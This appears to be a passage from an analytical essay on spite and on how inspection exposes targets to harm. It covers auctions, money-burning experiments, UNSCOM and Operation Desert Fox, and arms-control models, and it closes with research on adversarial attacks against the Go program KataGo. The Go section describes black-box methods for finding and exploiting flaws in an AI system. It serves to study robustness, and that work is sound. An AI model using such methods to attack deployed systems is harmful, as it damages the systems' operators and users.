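B does better still if it can commit to a bid and show it to A. With λ = 0.1, A would rather lose than win at any price above 63.6. If B commits to 64, A bids 63 and B gains 37. At λ = 0.5, A would outbid 64, because it would accept a loss of 4 to deprive B of 37. B would then have to commit to 74 and would gain 27. So B can benefit from publishing its bid even when A knows B's value, but B needs to know A's λ to choose the right bid.

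B must also commit before A does. If A has already committed to bidding 95, a selfish B can do no better than pay it. Sharma and Sandholm describe this as a bargaining problem and illustrate it with a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. When the bidders know each other's values, their method gives the same range of equilibrium prices for both types of auction. If those values are 60 and 100 and both bidders have λ = 0.1, the price can be anything from about 64 to 96.

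In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham find that revealing everyone's values reduces the seller's revenue in second-price auctions and increases it in first-price auctions. The following averages suggest why. They assume two bidders with λ = 0.5, whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

| Auction | Average price, values hidden | Average price, values known |
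|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 50 | 44 to 56 |
| First-price | 40 | 44 to 56 |

Brandt and colleagues' result fits the lower end of the range, where the bidder with the higher value gets the outcome it prefers. If the loser gets its preferred outcome instead, revealing values raises the price in both auctions.

The price is so high in a second-price auction with hidden values because every bidder whose value is below the top of the range overbids, and those with the lowest values overbid most. At λ = 0.5, a bidder who values the item at zero bids 25.

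Bids are also a poor guide to how spiteful someone is. Sharma and Sandholm show that when two bidders differ in spite, the more spiteful one bids as if its λ were higher than it is, and the less spiteful one as if its λ were lower. If A has λ = 0.5 and its rival is selfish, A bids exactly as it would if both bidders had λ = 1. If B assumed that A was as spiteful as its other rivals, B could easily misjudge how large a penalty would deter A.

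### Public bids in keyword auctions

Search engines auction the advertising slots beside their results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, the highest bidder gets the top slot, and each pays the bid of the advertiser just below. Zhou and Lukose (2006), in *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions*, study advertisers that raise a rival's price whenever they can do so without paying more themselves. Their behavior corresponds to a λ barely above zero.

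In their example, a click is worth $1.00 to advertiser B and $0.50 to advertiser A. The top slot gets twice as many clicks as the second, and a third advertiser bids $0.10. If B bids $1.00 and A bids $0.50, B gains 50 cents per click. A can raise its bid to $0.99 and cut B's gain to 1 cent per click, while still paying $0.10 per click for the second slot.

B's best response is to bid $0.98. This drops B to the second slot, where it gets half as many clicks but pays only 10 cents for each, so it earns the equivalent of 45 cents per top-slot click. A now pays 98 cents for clicks worth 50 cents, so it undercuts B in turn. They keep undercutting each other until B bids $0.56 and A bids $0.55. At that point B earns 45 cents in either slot and has no reason to move. Because B could respond, A costs B 5 cents per click instead of 49.

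With one vindictive pair, the bids can always settle. With three advertisers who are all vindictive towards one another, they may never settle, because the lowest bidder pushes up the price the middle one pays. Suppose a click is worth 30 cents to each of them, a fourth bidder offers 10 cents, and the second and third slots get 80% and 50% as many clicks as the first. If the lowest of the three bids less than 20 cents, the middle one gains by jumping to the top. If the lowest bids more than 17.5 cents, the middle one gains by dropping to third. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the middle one always has a reason to move.

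Such bidding was easy at the time because Overture, the company that ran Yahoo's keyword auctions, let anyone look up the current bids. Zhou and Lukose collected the top seven bids for each of 55 keywords related to "inkjet". About 40% of neighbouring bids were equal or one cent apart, as they would expect if advertisers were pushing up the price paid by the advertiser ranked just above them. They also cite GoToast, a commercial bidding program that offered a rule called Gap Jammer for this purpose.

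The bids alone do not show why advertisers placed them, though. Some may have kept habits or software settings from before Overture adopted second-price rules. Under the old rules, advertisers paid what they bid, and *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* describes automatic bidders that lowered a bid to one cent above the next-highest bid to save money. Zhou and Lukose also had no data on how the bids changed over time, so they could not see whether advertisers were reacting to one another.

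Even deliberate jamming may have been for profit, because it can exhaust a rival's budget and push it out of the auction. The jammer can then take the top slot at a lower price. The inkjet data are therefore better evidence of how cheaply an advertiser could harm a rival than of spite.

### Sealed bids and other payment rules

If advertisers could not see one another's bids, A would have to guess how high it could safely bid. In the first table, this uncertainty left B with between 20 and 36 when B's value was 100, depending on A's λ. But A may be able to work out B's value from previous auctions. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* mentions government procurement, where the same firms often compete repeatedly and past bids reveal their costs.

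The seller can also read the bids. In *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Porter and Shoham analyse a seller who does this in a second-price auction and then adds a fake bid to raise the winner's payment. This seller acts for profit but exploits the same weakness as a spiteful loser, so B needs to hide its bid from the seller as well as from A.

In a first-price auction with sealed bids, A cannot raise B's payment with a losing bid. But a spiteful A still bids more aggressively to stop B from winning cheaply, and B has to allow for this. With λ = 0.5 for both bidders and values between 0 and 100, the average price is 40, compared with 50 in a second-price auction. If both bidders were selfish, it would be about 33 in either auction.

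The advantage can reverse if one bidder is much more spiteful than the other. With spite weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Sharma and Sandholm calculate an average price of 63 in a first-price auction and 49 in a second-price auction. First-price rules also caused problems in keyword auctions, where advertisers could change their bids at any time. According to *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, competing automatic bidders repeatedly pushed prices up gradually and then let them drop suddenly.

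If the bidders know each other's values, B does better in a descending (Dutch) auction than in an ascending one. In a descending auction, the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. A can hurt B only by buying the item, and with λ = 0.1 it won't do so above 63.6, so B can wait until the price falls to that level. In an ascending auction, A can safely stay in until just before B would drop out. If both have λ = 0.1, Sharma and Sandholm's method gives a price of about 64 in the descending auction and 96 in the ascending one.

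The seller could also stop using bids to set the price. Suppose it fixes the price at 70 and tosses a coin if both want to buy. A, which values the item at 60, can then hurt B only by offering to buy it. If A wins the toss, it loses 10 and deprives B of 30, so it will make the offer only if λ is above 1/3. Each unit of B's loss now costs A 1/3 of a unit instead of nothing, but the seller has to guess a sensible price and will sometimes fail to sell.

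Sellers may not want to remove the weakness, because they benefit from spiteful bids. In *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, Tang and Sandholm (2012) look for the auction that earns the seller the most from such bidders. Their solution sometimes subsidizes the losers.

### Experiments with losing bidders

*Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* also reports an experiment with 84 students at Shinshu University in Japan. They bid in pairs for an item they could resell to the experimenters. In some auctions, the item was worth 700 yen to one bidder and 800 to the other, and both knew this. In others, each bidder's value was a random number from 500 to 800 that the other bidder could not see.

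When the students knew both values, those with the lower value overbid in 47% of sealed second-price auctions, compared with only 20% for those with the higher value. When they did not know each other's values, overbidding and underbidding were about equally common, and bids were on average within 1% of value.

This fits the idea that people overbid when they know how far they can safely go. However, a direct comparison supported it only weakly, because low-value bidders bid significantly more with known values in only part of the sample. One difficulty is that a student with a value near 500 could guess, without being told, that the other's value was higher. Some overbidding may also come from the pleasure of winning, an explanation the paper mentions from earlier research.

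Not everyone who knows how to harm someone at no cost will do it. The experiment in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* repeatedly gave people the chance to harm an anonymous stranger for free. According to Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained*, bidders made a first offer, and the experimenters revealed the highest one, then held a second round in which the winner would pay the second-highest bid. People tended to be spiteful either all the time or not at all, and 70% were consistent in how kind or spiteful they were.

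Some of the apparently spiteful bids could have had innocent explanations. For example, a person who had started too low might have raised a bid to the item's true value. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* checked for this and found that neither the bidders' values nor the item's price elsewhere explained the bids.

### Paying to destroy other people's earnings

A losing bidder can harm others without losing money, so auctions do not show how much people would give up to hurt someone. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, measured this more directly. They put 116 people, most of them Warwick University students, into groups of four. Each person first earned money by placing bets over ten rounds. Two members of each group, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, got extra money to bet with and a further gift at the end. Everyone could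 see how much the others had and which of them had received the gifts.

Each person could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the others' money. Burning one pound cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, depending on the session, and nobody could gain money by burning. Decisions were final and anonymous, and screens separated the participants. The experimenters had them leave one at a time so that they would not meet.

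In the 1998 sessions, 62.5% of participants burnt some of the others' money, and the average participant lost almost half of what they had. Misunderstanding explains little of this. Among those who seemed to understand the experiment, 58% still burnt money after the experimenters had told them aloud that they could not profit from doing so.

Zizzo and Oswald expected a price of 25 pence in the pound to deter almost everyone from burning, but they found no link between the price and whether people burnt at all. People did burn less at 25 pence, an average of about 525 units of the experimental currency, compared with about 940 at prices up to 10 pence. This effect was statistically weak, and it disappeared in some tests.

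This fits poorly with the threshold model behind the ten-site example, in which each agent attacks when the price of harm is below its λ. If these people had followed that rule, fewer would have burnt at 25 pence than at 2. In this range, a lower price seems to have led burners to do more damage without leading many more people to burn. Damage still rose by about 80%, which could be a serious problem for the target. The experiment did not test prices above 25 pence, where more people might have stopped.

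It is also doubtful that most burners were spiteful in the sense of wanting others to lose regardless of circumstances. They usually burnt the most money from the richest person in the group. Burners who had not received a gift destroyed far more of the money others had been given than of the money others had won by betting, which suggests they were correcting what they saw as an unfair advantage.

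Fear probably played a part as well. One person who had received a gift explained, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players", and so had burnt their money first. This resembles a pre-emptive attack on a spiteful rival. The experimenters also raised negative balances to zero, which may have distorted the results, because anyone who expected to end up below zero could burn others' money for free. Zizzo and Oswald found no sign that it did.

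Related experiments support the role of fairness. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) describes three experiments. In one, the computer carried out only one randomly chosen person's decisions, so nobody had a reason to worry about what the others would burn. The results were broadly similar, and across the three experiments 80% of those who burnt or redistributed money took at least as much from richer people as from poorer ones. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) describes another game, in which people paid to lower some incomes but also to raise others, which a purely spiteful person would never do. Inequality strongly influenced their choices.

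The unfair gifts may also explain why so many of Zizzo and Oswald's participants burnt money. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* predicted that 10% to 40% of its own participants would be spiteful, based on the lowest and highest rates in earlier experiments. It said the true figure could be lower, since those experiments had rarely made spite costly or let participants be generous instead.

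### Exposing the target and exposing the attack

Participants in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment could see how much each of the others had to lose, but not who was burning whose money. Someone who lost money couldn't tell which of the three other participants was responsible and had no chance to respond. The results therefore describe how people behave when they can see what their targets have to lose and can act anonymously.

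In the keyword auction, A could see from the public bids how high it could bid to harm B for free, but B could also see what A had done. If A alone had seen the bids, it could have held B's gain to 1 cent per click. Because B saw the attack, it could respond and keep a gain of 45 cents per click. The response could also be quick. Zhou and Lukose estimate that people searched for "inkjet" on Yahoo about 28 times an hour and clicked on an advertisement at most 7 times. Two automatic bidders could finish undercutting each other before either had paid for many clicks.

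The Shinshu experiment allows a similar comparison, because the students also took part in ascending auctions. In a sealed auction, the high-value bidder learns of an overbid too late to respond. In an ascending one, they can see their rival still bidding above 700 and drop out, leaving the rival with an item worth less than its price. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* predicts that this threat will discourage large overbids. Low-value bidders went to 750 or higher in 22% of ascending auctions, compared with 34% of sealed ones.

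Sharma and Sandholm's model predicts the opposite, with the loser pushing the price highest in an ascending auction. The difference is that their high-value bidder has a fixed λ. With a value of 100 and λ = 0.1, it drops out only at about 96, when it has little profit left to lose. In *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, bidders become more spiteful towards a rival that treats them spitefully, so the high-value bidder is willing to drop out sooner. The ascending format may also make mistakes less likely. But if that were the whole explanation, small overbids should have been rarer too, and the low-value bidder went above 700 in an estimated 58% of ascending auctions, compared with 49% of sealed ones.

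Exposing an attack restrains a spiteful agent only if someone can respond in a way the agent minds. In the example with values of 60 and 100, B could drop out of an ascending auction at 75 and leave A with a loss of 15. A would regret having stayed in if λ = 0.1, but would be glad if λ = 1, because B would have missed a gain of 25.

The earlier experiments with language models do not show how either type of exposure affects them. *Outraged AI* varied the fee for punishing, much as Zizzo and Oswald varied the price of burning, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues varied the social situation. A direct test would keep the fee the same and vary how much a model knows about its target's losses. It would also need to run each condition twice, once with the model's actions visible to the target and once with them hidden, because an inspection that reveals both the losses and the actions could increase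 one model's attacks and reduce another's.

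## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 1998

United Nations inspectors in Iraq saw inside weapons plants, research centres and government offices, whereas an advertiser in a keyword auction could see only its rival's bid. Iraq complained that the inspectors were spying for the United States, which was trying to bring down President Saddam Hussein. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed several of the organisations that the inspectors had been studying.

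### How the inspectors gained access

The inspections followed the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 of the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and to let inspectors check what it declared. The Arms Control Association points out that the burden of proof lay on Iraq and the resolution tied the lifting of economic sanctions to disarmament. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), did most of the checking. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) explains that Resolution 715 later added long-term monitoring so that Iraq could not rebuild what it had given up.

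*The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that more than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years. According to Gellman (1999), they began installing cameras in 1993, which came to cover more than 300 sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio.

UNSCOM did not understand how well Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. It then began to investigate the people hiding them, who turned out to be the people protecting Saddam. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) quotes an interview in which Scott Ritter, a former US marine who led this work for UNSCOM, said, "Saddam Hussein's bodyguards hide the weapons." *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that these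 forces used the same encrypted radio frequencies to protect Saddam and to hide the weapons. An inspector listening for orders to move a crate of documents could therefore also hear how Saddam's guards worked.

Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said he warned members of the Security Council about this overlap in early 1997. As a safeguard, UNSCOM's inspectors signed a pledge not to pass data to their governments. Ritter also told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that his team threw away anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety. But UNSCOM could not decode the recordings itself, so it had to give them to governments that had signed no such pledge.

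### What reached the United States

In January 1999, US officials confirmed one eavesdropping operation. Ekeus had approved it in 1996, and inspectors carried commercial radio scanners into Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. In early 1998, the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that relayed the signals to its National Security Agency. The officials told Lippman and Gellman that the United States had kept some of the material, including information that might help destabilise Saddam's government. They called it a by-product of the weapons search and said it had proved of little value.

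They also said that Washington had passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work, but UNSCOM had no independent way to check this. Ritter said that UNSCOM had received nothing from the new system by the time he resigned in August 1998. Before the takeover, in September 1996, Ekeus had given the head of the CIA a written complaint. According to this memo, quoted in Gellman (1999), UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions that year and the Americans had denied it access to the data.

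Sources disagree about whether UNSCOM's leaders knowingly helped the United States to spy. In Gellman's January article, confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said that Annan had convincing evidence that they did. Annan's spokesman said the same day that Annan had no such evidence. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekeus, denied that UNSCOM had ever spied for anyone.

The evidence for a second operation is weaker. In March 1999, Gellman reported that the American technicians who built the camera relays had hidden antennas in them. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which were useful to US military planners but not to weapons inspectors. Gellman cited classified documents and unnamed officials. According to these sources, the CIA had told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman but neither Ekeus nor Butler. Ekeus doubted the story because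 Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman refused to comment on whether the operation had been concealed from UNSCOM, but insisted that everything the United States did was in support of UNSCOM's mission.

If Gellman's sources were right, an inspection can expose a target even when the inspectors are honest and the target can examine their equipment.

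### Operation Desert Fox

On 15 December 1998, Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff. The United States and Britain began bombing the next day and continued for 70 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Desert Fox* gives totals of 415 cruise missiles and more than 600 aircraft sorties.

The plan covered 100 targets in seven categories. Published counts of the targets hit differ, perhaps because some include targets that the bombs missed. The table compares the figures in Arkin (1999), *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, with those in Conversino (2005), *Operation DESERT FOX*.

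| Category | Planned | Hit, according to Arkin | Struck, according to Conversino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 | 32 |
| Command and control, including palaces | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Security units accused of hiding weapons | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Weapons industry and production | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Republican Guard (elite army units) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Economic (oil equipment near Basra) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
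| Total | 100 | 87 | 97 |

The stated aims of the strikes were to "degrade" Iraq's ability to make and use weapons of mass destruction and to "diminish" the threat to its neighbours. But only 12 of the targets were sites that made weapons or missiles, while Arkin counts 49 that belonged to the regime itself. When a reporter asked the US defence secretary whether the strikes might also make the regime less stable, he replied that this "could be the consequence".

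Arkin makes the most direct claim about targeting. He writes that the folders UNSCOM compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis of the folders that pilots and missile crews used. He had been in contact with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning, but he names no source for this claim. Some details fit the claim. UNSCOM had catalogued equipment in missile plants that Iraq would find hard to replace, and the target list went down to the barracks of individual guard battalions. Sites connected with Saddam's protection made up a fifth of the 1998 list, whereas the coalition had hit only two such sites in 1991.

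Other accounts add less evidence than they seem to. Conversino agrees that the planners benefited from UNSCOM's information, but he relies partly on Arkin. Lynch reports that the targets bombed included several organisations UNSCOM had investigated and the home of the official who ran the concealment effort, but he says it "remains unclear" whether the eavesdropping guided the choice of targets. A later summary in Arms Control Today was firmer. According to its account of the press reports, the information had helped Washington to target the regime.

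The planners also had other sources. American and British pilots had mapped Iraq's air defences, the largest category of target, during years of patrols over parts of the country, and the coalition had already bombed some of the leadership sites in 1991. UNSCOM's information is more likely to have mattered for the strikes on security units and missile plants. It plausibly guided some of those strikes, but the public evidence does not show how many.

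The case therefore gives some support to the claim that inspection makes harm easier to inflict, but almost none to the claim that easier harm leads to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. According to Arkin, work on the target list began in October, after officials in Washington had decided that military action was inevitable. A spiteful attacker could have used the same target folders, but the bombing is not evidence of spite. The United States and Britain wanted to weaken a government they considered dangerous, and that aim is enough to explain the strikes even if neither country valued Iraq's losses for their own sake.

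The bombing also deprived the attackers of information about Iraq's weapons. The inspectors stayed out for four years, and in *Is Operation Desert Fox a Useful Comparison for Bombing Iran?*, Zenko quotes a Senate committee's finding that the CIA had no sources on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction after 1998. Former Iraqi officials later told investigators that they had been satisfied with the result because, if they had to live under sanctions, they preferred no inspections.

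### What the inspectors removed

The inspections should be judged by the weapons they eliminated as well as by what they may have revealed to bombers. Much of Iraq's arsenal survived the coalition's 43 days of bombing in 1991. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) credits UNSCOM with dismantling most of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities, as well as its ballistic missiles, by 1998.

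Desert Fox added little to this. The planners left out suspected chemical and biological production sites because they could not identify them with enough certainty. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, said bombing plants with both civilian and military uses was futile when chemical and biological weapons were so easy to make. The strikes set back Iraq's missile programme, by one to two years on Zinni's estimate, but work on missiles sped up after the inspectors left.

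At the time, nobody could be sure that UNSCOM had succeeded. When its staff left, they could not account for nearly 32,000 chemical munitions. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. Keeping the inspectors out to protect Iraq's security sites would also have left more of its weapons in place.

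### How much monitoring a deal can bear

The Iraqi dispute has a general form, which Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out as a model. State B may arm in secret, and state A may respond with war or an arms race. Each period of the game goes as follows:

1. A either attacks or offers B a division of whatever they are disputing.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, they fight.
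3. If B accepts, it decides whether to pay a cost *k* to try to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*.
4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *τ* (tau), which is higher if B is open to monitoring. A never detects an attempt that did not happen.

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either puts up with this or fights. In a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it finds no sign of arming. B then complies if

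*δ*[*q* + *τ*(1 − *q*)]*S* ≥ *δq*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

*δ* is the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to this one, and *S* is what they save if the deal holds rather than collapses. *W* is what a fight would be worth to B once it was armed, and *V* is what B gets if A punishes it. The left side is the reward that B risks by cheating, and the right side is what it hopes to gain. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum *τ* that meets this condition the transparency requirement. If A can reach this minimum with its own spies and satellites, the two can make a deal without inspections.

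Otherwise B has to open up, which may show A more than whether B is arming. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. As B's transparency *τ* rises, war becomes more valuable to A, until A would rather attack than keep any deal that B would accept. This limit, the security requirement, is the maximum for *τ*. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum *τ* is no higher than the maximum.

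An invented example shows how the range can close. Suppose the dispute is worth 10 per period and *δ* is 0.9, so its total worth is 100. War is worth 60 to A and 30 to B, but would be worth 90 to B if B were armed. Trying to arm lowers B's payoff by 1 per period and works 10% of the time, and A can detect 20% of attempts from outside. With these figures, A attacks at once if there is no deal.

| Value of war that moves from B to A for each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Detection at which A would rather attack | Deal possible? |
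|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | never | yes |
| 1 | 46% | above 71% | yes |
| 3 | 55% | above 37% | no |

The first row reflects one of the paper's more surprising results. If monitoring reveals only whether B is arming, some level of it always makes a deal possible, however tempted B is to cheat. Arms control therefore fails because A cannot promise to ignore the other things it learns, not because of distrust alone.

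Coe and Vaynman do not consider spite, but their model can include it. If A has a spite weight λ, the largest reward it will give B for complying shrinks by a factor of 1 + λ, so A must monitor B more closely to deter cheating. A also becomes more willing to use what it learns. In the second row of the table, the range of workable detection rates narrows from 46–71% to 53–62% at λ = 0.1 and disappears when λ reaches about one sixth. So spite that would rarely justify an attack by itself can rule out inspections that two selfish states would accept.

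The severity of the trade-off depends on what the inspectors need to see and what else is in the same place. Checking a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs requires visits to a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise. The trade-off is also worse for a secretive state, and worse still if the forces under inspection protect its rulers.

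### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq failed both requirements. Before 1991 it had come close to building a nuclear weapon without the United States realising how close, so the Americans could not rely on watching from outside. Inspections thorough enough to reassure them would have had to include Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Organization, which guarded him as well as hiding weapons. Captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, although by the late 1990s it had none.

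They conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied the United States. President Clinton said during Desert Fox that the best way to end the threat was a new Iraqi government, and MERIP blamed the later crisis over inspections on the American policy of regime change. If Washington wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found, no level of monitoring would have produced a deal. Iraq's conduct may also have had other causes. *Cheater's Dilemma* traces it to the problem of a government that has cheated and must decide how much to admit.

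Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, often in the open, so each navy could count its rivals' ships without inspections. Aircraft factories and conscripts were harder to assess because a country could quickly switch them from civilian to military use. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused them. Britain's stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany if inspections showed how weak Britain was.

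Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied supervision of German disarmament in the 1920s as evidence that inspections could have worked. Keiger (2006) views that supervision less favorably. He finds that the inspectors in Germany had much the same troubles as UNSCOM, including a lack of independent intelligence, and that both systems lasted barely seven years.

The Cold War provides a better test, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated twice over similar weapons with different results. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, once each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites could miss medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, so a treaty on those missiles needed inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and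 American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets.

The two sides reached a deal in 1987 by narrowing the inspections. The Americans asked for access to only one missile factory and designed a sensor for its exit that could identify banned missiles without revealing the details of others. The Soviet leadership also came to believe that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Some cheating was still possible, but both governments thought they would detect enough of it.

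This is the strongest of the three tests, although relations between the two countries had also improved by 1987. In all three, Coe and Vaynman rely largely on officials' statements to judge how severe the trade-off was, and officials may cite security when they dislike a deal for other reasons. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

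### Whether technology can separate monitoring from spying

The factory sensor worked because it revealed so little to the inspectors. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, asks whether newer tools, such as small satellites, drones and AI, will make such arrangements easier. She expects this to depend on three things.

Tools that let a state see more from outside should make agreements more likely. For example, satellites already photograph an adversary's bases, so using the pictures to check a treaty exposes nothing new. Tools that help a state hide things have the opposite effect, because inspectors then have to look more closely to be equally sure.

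The remaining factor is what Vaynman calls demonstrable control. A sensor with a fixed resolution, or one that the host can switch off, limits what the inspectors learn. But the host must also be able to verify those limits, and the inspecting side may have to explain how its equipment works to prove them. Verification can be hard. Iraq had agreed to the relay stations and could open them up, but if Gellman's sources were right, it still did not find the antennas.

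Sometimes the information inspectors need would also help an attacker. If a state has to reveal where its bases are so that inspectors can confirm that they hold no banned weapons, the list of bases is also a list of targets. In other cases, a narrower test may be enough, such as the methods researchers are developing to check a nuclear warhead without learning its design. Vaynman's conclusion is mixed and fairly pessimistic, because states may turn down better monitoring tools for fear of what else the tools would reveal.

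Another option is a neutral monitor that sees everything and reports only whether the state is complying, much like the secure box in which two programs inspect each other's code. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would in principle remove the trade-off. UNSCOM was supposed to be such a monitor, but it depended on one of the interested governments for its equipment, its technicians and much of its decoding.

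## Game-playing programs and language models that study their opponents

The planners of Desert Fox had so many other sources that nobody can say how much the inspections helped them. Attacks on programs are easier to study, because researchers can decide exactly what an attacker sees and count how often it wins. The most detailed measurements come from the board game Go, where the attacker could test its target's reactions but not look inside it. In an experiment with simulated football, the attacker could also see the target's internals. Since 2025, researchers have also studied language models that read each other's programs.

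### A weak player that beats a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses this network to search possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger. With 4,096 steps of search per move, it is already much better than the best human players.

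The attacker could see the network's output for any position but could not read its weights. This access is close to mixed-strategy simulation, because the network returns a probability for each possible move. The attacker could also play as many games as it liked against a fixed copy. Since KataGo's entire training history was public, the attacker could practise on weak early versions before stronger ones.

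The first attacker trained for about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of what KataGo's own training had used. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

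They trained a new attacker against the repaired program. This took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training, and uncovered a different flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99%, and it often sees the danger only one move before the capture. The flaw had nothing to do with the repair, since the attacker did just as well against the original program:

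| KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million steps, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so searching for longer is not a practical defence.

Both attackers play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo only because they learned to exploit its mistakes. The repair seems to have increased the compute needed for the next attack about a hundredfold, but that figure overstates the repair's effect, because the new attacker also trained against a KataGo that used search.

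Wang and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by predicting KataGo more exactly. The first attacker relied on a fragile trick. When KataGo used 8 steps of search, this attacker won 15% of games if it predicted replies from the network alone, and 88% if it also simulated the search. The second attacker exploited a deeper flaw, and simulating the search made no difference at the levels the researchers could test. The ring resembles the bug in the bank's recovery page, which Alice could exploit without predicting any of Bob's random choices.

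Once someone has found such a flaw, others can use it without any access to the target. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other people used the same idea against several other top programs. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these wins are surprising, because the attacker loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one.

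### Repairs that work against only one attacker

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games (0.08% at first) started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 steps of search.

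Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was longer training on such positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a flaw and KataGo then trained against that attacker. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence, with the same access as before.

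| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row describes a different attacker. The first found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rest used variations on the ring. Attacking still took much less computing than building the target. For example, the attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computing used to build the program it beat, and the one that won 42% used 26%.

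The repairs did make the program harder to beat. When it searched 4,096 steps per move, the attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games, whereas the ring attack had won 97% against the original KataGo at that level. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, and each repaired program usually beat every attacker it had practised against.

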